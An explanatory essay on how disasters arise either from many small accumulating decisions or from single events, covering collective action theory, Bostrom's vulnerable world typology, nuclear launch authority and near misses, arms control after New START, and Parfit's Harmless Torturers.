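# Harms that build up from many small decisions, and catastrophes caused by a single event

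## Two ways a disaster can come about

Accumulative harm is serious damage that many small acts cause together, though none is meant to cause it. The best-known example is carbon dioxide emissions, which together warm the planet even though no single car journey does so noticeably. Economists worked out much of the logic of accumulative harm by studying cases far smaller than climate change. A single-event catastrophe is a disaster that follows from one identifiable event or decision, such as the launch of nuclear missiles.

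The Cornell economist Alfred Kahn (1966) used a railway as his example in *The tyranny of small decisions*. In the 1950s a passenger line served Ithaca, a city in New York State. It was the only way in or out that worked in all weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, and people often went by car, bus or plane when they could. Ticket sales no longer covered its costs, and the company closed it in May 1959, to the dismay of the people who had stopped taking it, according to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), a short retelling of the story.

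Each traveller had judged their own interests correctly. Someone with a car and a clear road had no reason to take the slower train, and one more ticket would not have saved the line. Each also assumed that the train would still be running on the next snowy day. The company had one large decision to make, whether to keep the service or close it, and had only total ticket sales to go by. Those sales did not include what people would have paid to keep the train available in case they needed it. In the passage that Futility Closet quotes, Kahn makes the general point that if a hundred customers each choose x, and the market outcome is therefore 100x, the same hundred might have voted against that outcome if they had been asked.

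Kahn also proposed a test, which was to ask each resident how much they would pledge every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service. If the pledge was higher than what the resident actually spent on tickets, the closure was to that extent a market failure. The evidence that pledges in Ithaca would have exceeded spending is thin, because Kahn consulted only his own willingness to pay, and people often pledge more in answer to a hypothetical question than they would actually pay. But the mechanism is the same whether or not this train was worth its cost.

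Small decisions can also change the options open to the next person. Living Economics' *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*, an online summary of Kahn's argument, describes how railways that lost passengers found it harder to attract capital and competent managers. Service got worse, which gave the remaining passengers more reason to drive. Even when congestion slowed driving, people could sensibly keep driving as long as the trains were deteriorating faster.

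The ecologist William Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, applied the idea to land and water. Between 1950 and 1970, almost half the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared. Nobody planned this; people converted hundreds of small tracts one at a time, and no one asked the public whether it wanted to keep the marshes. (Odum thinks it probably did, though he cites no survey.) In Florida, people added drainage canals, roads, retirement villages and wells for Miami's drinking water, also one at a time. Together these reduced the flow of surface water into Everglades National Park, made droughts worse and encouraged unnaturally hot fires. Odum wanted stronger high-level agencies to set limits for the small decisions. He was not hopeful, because such agencies get caught in their own procedures and leave the decisions to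 lower levels by default, and because planners find it much easier to rule on one tract of land than to draw up a policy for a whole coast.

In Ithaca, the people who made the choices lost something they valued, but much of the loss from a drained marsh falls on people who haven't drained any marsh. That part of the loss is an externality, the economists' term for a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who acts.

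Two other writers supplied the general theory. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson argued that members of a large group will not contribute to something that benefits them all unless someone compels them or offers each contributor a separate reward. In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), Garrett Hardin described herdsmen who share an open pasture. Each herdsman keeps the whole gain from adding an animal but shares the damage from overgrazing with everyone else, so they all keep adding animals until the herds ruin the pasture.

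Both describe a collective action problem, in which each party does best by not contributing, though all would be better off if all contributed. The group fails to provide a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped to provide it. Free riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. Contributing can mean holding back, as when a herdsman keeps his extra cow off the pasture. When thousands of people have each done a little, responsibility may spread so widely that no one is clearly accountable or feels bound to act, which is called diffusion of responsibility.

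### A sum, a threshold, or one act that suffices

How much one act matters depends on how the acts combine. In the simplest case, their effects add up. Suppose that each of 1,000 people can do something that earns them 10 euros but costs everyone in the group, including them, 0.02 euros. One such act costs the group 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 euros, twice what it earns. The person who acts bears only 0.02 euros of that cost and comes out 9.98 euros ahead. The other 999 people bear the remaining 19.98 euros, which is an externality. If all 1,000 act, each gains 10 euros, loses 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 euros, and ends up 10 euros worse off than if nobody had acted.

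| Number of others who act | Result for someone who acts (euros) | Result for someone who holds back (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +9.98 | 0 |
| 499 | 0 | −9.98 |
| 999 | −10.00 | −19.98 |

In every row, acting leaves a person 9.98 euros better off than holding back. That makes this a prisoners' dilemma, the game form of the collective action problem, in which each person does best by not contributing, whatever the others do. (The name comes from a story about two arrested suspects, each of whom does better by confessing, whatever the other does.) Better information does not solve the problem, because someone who has studied the whole table still gains by acting. A charge of more than 9.98 euros per act can solve it by making the act unprofitable, and a charge of 19.98 euros makes the actor pay for all the damage to other people. Partial success also helps. If 300 of the 1,000 people hold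 back, the damage to each member of the group falls from 20 euros to 14.

Damage sometimes has a threshold, a total at which it stops growing gradually and a much larger loss occurs. Take the same 1,000 people and the same gain of 10 euros, but suppose the acts do no damage until 600 people have acted, when every member of the group loses 50 euros. The 600th act costs the group 50,000 euros, and later acts add nothing because the loss has already happened. The 600th act looks exactly like the rest, and in most real cases nobody could say which act caused the loss. Philosophers call the resulting puzzle the inefficacy problem: why is a single act wrong if the outcome would be as bad without it?

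A threshold also changes the incentives. Someone who knows that exactly 599 others will act does better to hold back, because acting would earn 10 euros but trigger a loss of 50. In every other case acting still pays, because with fewer than 599 others the total stays below the threshold, and with 600 or more the loss happens anyway. So restraint can be in a person's own interest, but only if that person knows both where the threshold is and how many others will act.

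Some arrangements turn such a problem into a coordination game, in which each party gains by contributing if enough others do too. Ithaca's railway could have been one. Suppose the company had sold annual passes for 50 dollars, let only pass-holders board, and needed to sell 600 passes to keep running. Suppose also that a year's access was worth 80 dollars to each buyer. Buying a pass then leaves a person 30 dollars better off if at least 599 others buy one, and 50 dollars worse off if too few do. Nobody can ride without paying, but people may still doubt that others will buy. If everyone expects poor sales, everyone is right to keep the money, and the line closes. A promise of refunds if sales fell short would remove that danger. It would not help with the 1,000 people in the sum, who gain by acting even when they trust one another completely.

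In other cases a single act is enough. Let n actors each have a probability p of causing the disaster in a given year, independently of one another. The chance that a particular actor does not cause it is 1 − p, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n, and the chance that at least one does is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If ten actors each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster that year is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. Over ten years it is 63%. If five of them give up the capability, the yearly chance drops to 4.9%, and halving the probability for all ten has almost exactly the same effect. Independence is a strong assumption. If the same international crises made all ten dangerous at once, the yearly chance of at least one disaster could be as low as 1%.

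How a disaster comes about determines what a policy has to achieve. When harm builds up from many small acts, a measure that stops nine in ten of them removes nine tenths of the damage. But if one act is enough to cause a disaster, and 1,000 people each have a 1% chance of committing it in a given year, a disaster that year is almost certain. A measure that disarms 900 of them still leaves a 63% chance.

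### How writers on global risk classify disasters

The philosopher Nick Bostrom builds a typology of dangerous technologies around these patterns in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and his hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one. More exactly, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from preparing crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them.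 By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

Bostrom's "easy nukes" put mass destruction within reach of individuals or small groups. He imagines a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Almost nobody wants to destroy a city, but one person in a million would still be thousands of people worldwide. Secrecy would fail, as the formula above implies, because a single physicist could spread the method by publishing it, and others would rediscover it anyway. The devastation in "easy nukes" comes from hundreds of people who each destroy at least one city, since Bostrom does not require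 that one person be able to end civilization alone. In a biological variant, a five-person team works for a year on an agent that would kill billions in a single release, so one successful team would be enough.

In "safe first strike", the capability stays with a few powerful states, and the danger comes from their incentives. Bostrom asks what the Cold War would have been like if submarines had been easy to track, missile launches hard to detect, and warheads so fragile that one explosion destroyed others over a wide radius. Neither side could then have counted on retaliating. The side that struck first would have survived more or less unharmed, or at least believed it would, and fear that the other side would strike first could have pushed an otherwise cautious government into war.

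In what Bostrom calls "worse global warming", the devastation comes from many people who each have a reason to do something slightly damaging, rather than from any one actor. His example is an Earth whose climate responds several times more strongly to carbon dioxide, so that emissions cause 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of the three or so he would otherwise expect. He includes a further type, "surprising strangelets", for pure accidents, such as a physics experiment that turns out to convert ordinary matter into a form that consumes the planet. Even perfectly coordinated actors would have gone ahead with the experiment, because they had misjudged the risk. A misjudgement of this sort occurred in 1954, when American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield about 6 megatons and it yielded 15, because they had left one lithium isotope out of their calculations.

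Bostrom expects that changing what people want would do little to prevent either kind of disaster. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to commit mass destruction would reduce the risk from easily used weapons by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to cause a catastrophe, and for some weapons one would be enough. For accumulative harm, he imagines an act that saves each person who does it some fraction of a year's income but devastates civilization if half the world's population does it. He thinks a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt half the world. If greater altruism raised that threshold to 2%, it would avert the disaster only if the saving were between 1 and 2%.

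That leaves two remedies. He prescribes preventive policing against "easy nukes", meaning that states can watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who starts to prepare an act of mass destruction. In an extreme version, everyone would wear a neck tag with cameras and microphones, software would interpret the recordings in real time, and officers would step in when something looked suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about 140 dollars per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He prescribes global governance against "safe first strike" and "worse global warming", strong enough to make states cooperate even where they have powerful reasons to refuse. Domestic surveillance does nothing to prevent a first strike, because the state itself is the danger. It doesn't solve the climate problem either, because even if governments could enforce any emissions rule perfectly,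 too few would be willing to adopt one.

The obvious objection to the policing is that it could be used for tyranny. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) makes this point about AI-assisted surveillance in general, rather than about Bostrom's proposal. A totalitarian regime could use a system that can catch someone engineering a pandemic to identify exactly whom to repress. Bostrom says he leaves the drawbacks of both remedies almost entirely aside, and he recommends neither outright. But the objection is stronger than that disclaimer suggests, because in some of his scenarios the surveillance has to be in place before anyone makes the dangerous discovery. People would then live with the risk of tyranny as soon as the system started operating, to guard against an invention that may never come. The objection is much weaker against an agreement on emissions, which requires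 monitoring fuel and smokestacks more than people.

Other writers start from the outcome. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could achieve. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), treats it as a single decisive event that can happen only once. This makes it possible to estimate how likely an asteroid impact or an engineered pandemic is to cause such a catastrophe in the coming century, and to compare the estimates. Ord includes slower processes as "risk factors", conditions such as tension between great powers that make a catastrophe more likely but are not catastrophes themselves.

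Liu and colleagues object to this concentration on events. They first presented their argument in 2016, before Ord's book, and aimed it at an earlier definition of Bostrom's and the research that followed from it, but it also applies to Ord. They mostly accept the definition of the outcome, but argue that researchers have looked for discrete events that lead to it quickly and directly, and have neglected slower, more complicated routes. Karin Kuhlemann also criticizes this neglect, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh addresses it for AI by separating decisive from accumulative risks. Liu and colleagues note that past civilizations mostly declined through long and complicated processes, which is why their title refers to "boring apocalypses."

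They propose to write existential risk as a product:

risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

The hazard is the external source of danger. Vulnerability is a weakness in human systems that makes people more likely to succumb to the hazard, and exposure is the extent to which the two meet. For example, an earthquake is a hazard, badly built houses are a vulnerability, and putting those houses in an earthquake zone creates the exposure. Vulnerabilities can be grouped by how they arise, using categories from law. Some are omissions, such as the lack of a defence against asteroids. Some resemble negligence, such as a power grid so centralized and uniform that a solar flare could disable much of it. Others are deliberate, as when a nuclear state keeps its missiles ready for launch on warning and accepts a higher chance of an accident for the sake of deterrence.

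The formula is of little use for calculation. Liu and colleagues give no units or estimates for the three factors, and the factors are not independent, since a society that knows about a hazard may build better houses. They also concede that some hazards are too large for the other factors to matter. Building codes, for example, would not help if a physics experiment destroyed the planet. The formula is more useful as a list of places to intervene. Someone who looks only at hazards will try to prevent the earthquake, or at best predict it, and may never ask who approved the houses. Liu and colleagues worry in particular that a neat technical fix for one hazard will give politicians an excuse not to address weaknesses that cost more to correct.

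### When the two kinds mix

Many real dangers involve both accumulative harm and a single-event catastrophe. Small decisions can weaken a system until it collapses in an event it would once have survived. Liu and colleagues give the example of food. Growers across the world have come to rely on a few uniform staple crops, though nobody decided that they should, and a single engineered crop disease could now do far more damage than it would have done to a more varied supply. The Ithaca railway is a smaller example, since people travelled by car for years before a single decision closed it. Bostrom suggests that warming, too, would be more dangerous if greenhouse gases built up for a long time without much visible harm and temperatures then shot up.

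As an example of such a case, suppose that a system can at first absorb any shock smaller than 100 units, and that a larger one arrives with a probability of 0.1% a year. The chance of collapse within ten years is about 1%. Then 1,000 people each do something that lowers the limit by 0.08 units, so the system can absorb only 20 units. If shocks above that size arrive with a probability of 5% a year, the chance of collapse within ten years is about 40%. None of the thousand acts would have caused a collapse by itself in an ordinary year, and the shocks are no more frequent or violent than before. An inquiry held afterwards would correctly find that the shock that day caused the collapse, but most of the risk came from the thousand acts. People could have reduced that risk years earlier by limiting those acts, without knowing what the shock would be.

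## Nuclear launch: a disaster that a few people can start

One person's order could start a nuclear war. In the United States that person is the president, who needs nobody's consent. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces this "sole authority" to August 1945, when President Truman took control of the new weapons after the military had planned the bombing of Japan largely without him. The rule was partly a safety measure, since it kept generals from using the bomb on their own initiative.

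### From a warning to a launch

A missile from Russia takes roughly 30 minutes to reach the continental United States, according to Dumbacher's Council on Foreign Relations explainer, *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* Infrared satellites detect the heat of its engines almost at once. They send the data to NORAD (the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks), Strategic Command (which runs the US nuclear forces) and a command centre in the Pentagon. Officers there judge how likely it is that the attack is real. Ground radars provide an independent check, but only about ten minutes after launch.

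The officers then hold an emergency conference. They usually bring in more senior people step by step, though in a massive surprise attack they would probably call the president immediately. The head of Strategic Command would explain the strike options. Planners have prepared these in advance, and a military aide carries them in a briefcase near the president. Advisers can argue against a strike but can't veto it. Analysts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide.

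To give the order, the president proves his identity with a code printed on a card. The Pentagon centre can send the launch message about a minute later. It is reportedly only 150 characters long and includes the codes that unlock the missiles. Crews can launch land-based missiles two minutes after receiving it and submarine missiles after about 15 minutes, and nobody can recall a missile after launch.

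Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles. A crew casts one vote to launch when both officers turn their keys together, and two votes launch the squadron's missiles. If each crew independently had a 50% chance of refusing, the missiles would still launch 81% of the time. Crews also have little basis for refusing, because they sit underground and do not know why the president gave the order.

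A president who wanted to launch a nuclear strike with no attack under way would have more time and meet more resistance. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officers would ask what was going on and call in advisers, and the law obliges them to refuse an illegal order. But this check depends on a few senior people. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by President Nixon's behaviour, told commanders to consult him or Henry Kissinger before carrying out a nuclear order, though they had no legal duty to comply with that instruction.

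William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Tom Collina argue that the system pushes a president towards launching on warning, because the attack may destroy missiles in fixed silos if he waits. This is a milder form of the pressure in Bostrom's "safe first strike". Defenders of the system reply that enough US weapons would survive an attack for the president to wait and retaliate later. They are right that he has no military need to hurry, but he would still have only minutes to decide whether to launch immediately.

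Russia publishes much less about its procedure. Satellites and radars send warnings to the military leadership. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each have a briefcase linked to the command system. Official doctrine gives the decision to the president, but outside analysts disagree about whether he can send a valid order alone. The doctrine also allows Russia to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable information about a ballistic missile attack, so it too might launch before anything had landed. Missiles from a submarine near its coast could arrive in 10 to 15 minutes, leaving its leaders even less time than a US president has.

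### Three near misses

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US destroyers in the Atlantic trapped a Soviet submarine, B-59, and dropped small practice charges to make it surface. The US government had told the Soviet government what the signal meant, but the crew apparently never got the message. The Americans did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. According to Vadim Orlov, who led a radio intelligence team on board, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war might already have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. He then consulted the boat's political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

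Historians dispute how close the submarine's captain came to firing. Orlov told his story decades later, and other Soviet submariners doubted it. In 1997, Arkhipov said the danger was greatest after the boat had surfaced, when US aircraft fired near it and a captain could have mistaken this for an attack. Orlov's account does not include the vote described in the popular version, in which Arkhipov was the only one of three officers to say no.

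The best-documented case is the false alarm at NORAD on 9 November 1979. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained it to President Carter in a memorandum attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House paper. A test simulation of an attack had entered the live warning system, which automatically sent it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD's screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The staff could not immediately tell that the attack was simulated, so they started the alert procedure. Within a minute, officers at other command centres noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Officers dismissed the warning in less than six minutes, in a conference one level below the one that would have included the president.

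Brown wrote that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force, although air defence fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, gives a more alarming account, in which missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, reports that the screens showed 1,400 missiles and that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. The eight minutes are hard to reconcile with Brown's six, and Brown had an interest in reassuring the president. In a famous story, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took a call at three in the morning and was about to wake the president when he learned that the alarm was false. Notes by his assistant William Odom, published in 2020, raise doubts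 about this story, and Brzezinski may have confused two different alarms.

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the centre near Moscow that monitored the Soviet warning satellites. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and relations with Washington were very bad. The system indicated one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Petrov knew the system was new and had faults, and he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He reported a false alarm, though he was not certain it was one. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently registered on the satellites as rocket exhaust.

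Petrov had no power to launch anything, so the claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war is exaggerated. His superiors would have looked for radar confirmation, and some specialists doubt that they would have retaliated against five missiles. Much of the evidence about his reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later. Still, if he had reported that the attack was real, nervous leaders would have had only minutes to respond.

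### The unilateralist's curse

B-59 was one of four submarines that Moscow had sent towards Cuba, each with a nuclear torpedo that its officers could physically fire without a code from home. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies situations of this kind, in which any one of several people can take a step that affects all of them. Even if everyone cares only about the common good, someone will take the step more often than is best for the group when each person acts on their own judgement. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem in auctions, the "winner's curse", in which the highest bidder tends to be someone who has overestimated what the item is worth.

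Suppose that five commanders want to save as many lives as possible, and each can fire a weapon that might end a crisis. Firing would kill 10,000 more people than it saved, but the commanders can only estimate this. Four of them expect a net loss of 25,000, 14,000, 11,000 and 6,000 lives, and the fifth expects a net gain of 2,000. The average estimate is a net loss of 10,800, which is close to the truth. But the fifth commander fires, so the person who most underestimates the harm decides for everyone.

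Suppose each estimate has a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10,000. A commander fires by mistake if he underestimates the loss by more than 10,000, and the probability of that is about 16%. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the five fires is 1 − 0.84^5, or 58%. With ten commanders it is 82%. The example already assumes that every commander has perfect intentions, so better intentions would not reduce these chances.

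The result depends heavily on how many of the five have to agree. The last column of the table is for the opposite case, in which firing would save 10,000 lives.

| Who must agree before anyone fires | Chance of firing when it does harm | Chance of not firing when it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 58% | 0.01% |
| At least three of five | 3% | 3% |
| All five | 0.01% | 58% |

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone in such situations. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted without permission have often done good, and stresses the original paper's concession that the historical record does not clearly support the principle. This is a serious objection to a general rule, but it is weaker where an irreversible mistake could kill millions.

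*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people who allow for the chance that they are wrong largely avoid the problem. In the example, the fifth commander could notice that four others with the same aims and the same power have not fired, and conclude that he is probably wrong. But he can do this only if he knows what the others are doing and has time to think. Savitsky had little time and, out of contact with Moscow, knew little about what others were doing.

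The figures in the table also assume that the commanders' errors are independent. If all five commanders look at the same false display, they may all make the same mistake, and a vote between them adds little. In 1979 the simulated attack appeared on screens at command centres in three countries, and a poll of the people watching them would have been worthless. The officers found the error because the satellites and radars gave them separate evidence.

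### Locks, second keys and their limits

Because so few people can start a disaster, governments can put controls on each of them. A two-person rule works like the bottom row of the table. If one officer in 1,000 were willing to launch without authority, both officers would be willing in only one randomly chosen pair in a million, assuming neither influences the other. Since the 1960s the United States has also fitted weapons with permissive action links, locks that open only with a code from higher command. Knight-Boyle considers an accidental or unauthorized US launch extremely unlikely because of these controls.

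But these controls don't stop a president who makes a bad decision. Requiring a second person to approve the president's launch order would reduce that danger. As the last column shows, it could also weaken deterrence, because an adversary might hope to prevent retaliation by killing or cutting off the second person. This drawback is much smaller for a first strike, when there is usually time to consult. Some members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to strike first, but Dumbacher reports that few colleagues have signed on. Another proposal would let the president order retaliation during an attack but delay carrying it out until a set time. Dumbacher thinks the military is unlikely to adopt it, because it could weaken deterrence and worry allies.

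Governments use hotlines to deal with misunderstandings between them. The United States and Russia each have a nuclear risk reduction centre that operates around the clock. On 11 September 2001 the Americans used theirs to assure the Kremlin that their heightened defences were not aimed at Russia, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. The two countries also tell each other before they launch certain missiles, so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack.

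### How small lapses prepare a large accident

The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan asked in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) whether good organization can make such a system safe. One theory is that backups, training and learning from mistakes can nearly eliminate accidents. Another, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, is that serious accidents are bound to happen when a system's parts interact in complicated ways and there is little time to intervene. Sagan chose the US nuclear forces as a hard test for Perrow's theory because they had never had an accidental nuclear war or an accidental nuclear explosion. He found so many near-accidents in their records that he mostly agreed with Perrow.

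On 25 October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm. The intruder was probably a bear. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned that alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile heading for Florida. Someone had been running a test tape simulating an attack just as a satellite came over the horizon. NORAD also mistook a simulation for an attack in 1979.

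In a 1979 memorandum, Brown told Carter that new rules for the test computer had eliminated the possibility of another such incident. The rules did deal with that cause, but NORAD's computers produced false warnings on 3 June 1980 and again three days later. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that some bomber crews started their engines on the second occasion. Worn-out computer chips caused some of the false warnings of that period. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Brown now advised Carter to be prepared for another false warning, though he expected human safeguards to prevent a crisis.

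Brown could point out that people had caught every error. That is evidence that the safeguards work, but it comes mostly from alarms in calm periods. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that low tension in 1979 made officers sceptical from the start. By some estimates the system has 250 separate parts on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The Pentagon is replacing many of them, and Knight-Boyle warns that the modern equipment will be more exposed to cyberattacks than the old, which was safe from most of them because it had no internet connection. Sagan later argued that adding guards and checkers can make everyone less careful, because each expects someone else to catch the mistake (diffusion of responsibility).

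Unlike emissions, these lapses do no cumulative damage, since a miswired alarm harms nobody until something sets it off. Preventing half of the false warnings would still roughly halve the risk that one leads to a launch, because each has only a small chance of doing so. Much of the work of preventing a nuclear war consists of correcting small faults, even though the war itself would be a single event.

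Nobody knows how likely a nuclear catastrophe is. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2024, the median nuclear expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median among "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, was 1%. Spread evenly over 21 years, these figures come to about 0.24% and 0.05% a year. The experts know more about the weapons, but their estimates may be too high, because people who worry about nuclear war may be more likely to make a career of studying it. The superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that were settled within a year or two, which is weak evidence of skill at judging rare disasters. In a 2005 survey by Senator Richard Lugar, the average estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the following ten years was 29%. No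 attack occurred, but this does not prove the respondents wrong, since their average estimate implied a 71% chance of that outcome.

### The arms race and the end of New START

The size of nuclear arsenals is a collective action problem between states. Each government may feel safer with more weapons, but if they all build more, each faces larger arsenals and none gains an advantage. In January 2022, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France promised to prevent an arms race that "would benefit none and endanger all" (The White House, *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races*, 2022).

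If the arms race is a prisoners' dilemma, each side has reason to break a promise to stop unless there is a penalty for doing so. If it is a coordination game, the main obstacle is doubt about what the others are doing. Inspections can remove much of that doubt, because there are few parties and their missiles and bombers are large enough to count. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a class of missiles, and in 1991 they agreed to make deep cuts in long-range weapons. The number of warheads worldwide has fallen from 70,000 at the height of the Cold War to roughly 12,000.

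New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. It had capped each side at 700 deployed missiles and bombers. President Putin had offered to keep to its limits while the two sides worked on a replacement. President Trump rejected the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), or did not respond to it, according to Dawn's *Xi and Putin unite in criticism of US on nuclear, security issues*. The US government now says that real arms control must include China.

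*Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, a Polish analysis published by Portal Obronny, gives China about 600 warheads, against 3,700 in the US stockpile and 4,400 in the Russian one. A freeze at present levels would make that gap permanent. China also has a particular reason to dislike inspections. It promises not to use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent depends on enough weapons surviving an attack, and with a small arsenal that depends partly on hiding them. Inspections could reassure the United States, but they could also reveal the locations it would need to target.

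Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first summit of the three countries. They repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no timetable and agreed to no limits. The Arms Control Association calls this useful but badly insufficient, because the five powers have held a nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. More encouragingly, Xi's statement left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it joins any talks, as the Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes, although the omission is weak evidence of a change in policy.

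More modest measures may be easier to agree on. The United States has proposed that all five powers notify one another of missile launches and set up a shared channel for crises, but the proposal had not won consensus as of May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China already has a notification agreement with Russia but none with the United States. It voluntarily warned Washington before its submarine missile test in July 2026, though reportedly at short notice. The European Council on Foreign Relations also suggests a voluntary three-way cap at New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China is unlikely to reach even if it loads every launcher it has.

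## Parfit's Harmless Torturers: does one small contribution count?

A commander who fires a nuclear torpedo knows that his act matters, but someone who drives to work through a smoggy city may doubt that one more car makes a difference. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit tested that doubt with two imaginary cases.

In Parfit's first case, the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers each have one victim. Every victim is already in mild pain when the day begins. Each torturer turns the switch on his victim's instrument a thousand times. The victim cannot notice the effect of any single turn, but is in severe pain after all thousand. In the second case, the Harmless Torturers, each torturer later presses a button that instead turns the switch once on every one of the thousand instruments. Each instrument still gets a thousand turns, so the victims suffer the same severe pain, but no torturer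 makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse.

The torturers mean to cause pain, and one could condemn them for that alone. Parfit cared more about people who mean no harm. He describes fishermen who overfish a large lake much as Hardin's herdsmen overgraze their pasture. Each thinks his trivial effect on the others' catches does not count. None of them does anything he believes to be wrong, but after a few seasons they cannot feed their children. A commuter who drives instead of taking the bus saves some time but may delay a thousand other people by two seconds each, which adds up to 33 minutes. A car owner who doesn't repair a broken exhaust filter adds imperceptibly to the pollution that a whole city breathes. In a small community, nobody could do great harm without giving someone a serious grievance. Parfit thinks our ordinary moral habits date from such communities and mislead us in large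 ones.

The inefficacy problem can be written as an argument:

1. An act is wrong because of its effects on other people only if it leaves someone worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. In cases like these, no single act leaves anyone worse off.
3. Nothing else is wrong with the act. The person breaks no promise and means no harm.
4. So nobody acts wrongly, even though together they do serious harm.

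Few people can accept the conclusion. Some philosophers deny that single acts are as harmless as they seem. Others grant that the acts are harmless and look for another reason not to do them.

### Parfit's own answers

Parfit believed that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. If so, each Harmless Torturer slightly worsens the pain of a thousand people, and in total he causes as much suffering as he used to inflict on one. Many people find this hard to accept, because pain that feels the same seems to be the same. But if no turn of the switch makes the pain worse, then the pain after one turn is no worse than at the start, the pain after two turns is no worse than after one, and so on up to a thousand, so the severe pain at the end is no worse than the mild pain at the start. To avoid that absurd conclusion, they must either accept that pain can get worse unnoticeably or give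 up the rule that if A is no worse than B, and B is no worse than C, then A is no worse than C.

Since many readers would still reject the idea of unnoticeable pain, Parfit preferred to base his argument on what the torturers do together. He argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. Suppose two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Given what the other does, neither gunman makes a difference to whether the man dies, but both plainly act wrongly.

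The two explanations lead to different verdicts when only one torturer comes to work. Natural causes happen to have already put the victims in as much pain as 500 turns would, and he presses his button once. If it is wrong to add unnoticeably to a thousand people's pain, he acts as badly as ever. If the wrong is belonging to a group that together does harm, he has done nothing wrong, because he acted alone. Parfit was inclined to condemn him but knew many people who would not.

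It is also hard to say who belongs to the group. Parfit defined it as the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Without the word "smallest", Fred Astaire would count as an accomplice of the two gunmen, since the man would also have lived if all three had acted differently. Julia Nefsky points out in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* that a torturer can deny belonging to the group that did the harm, because his turn changed nothing. She adds that Parfit later admitted that his rules excluded the acts he wanted to condemn.

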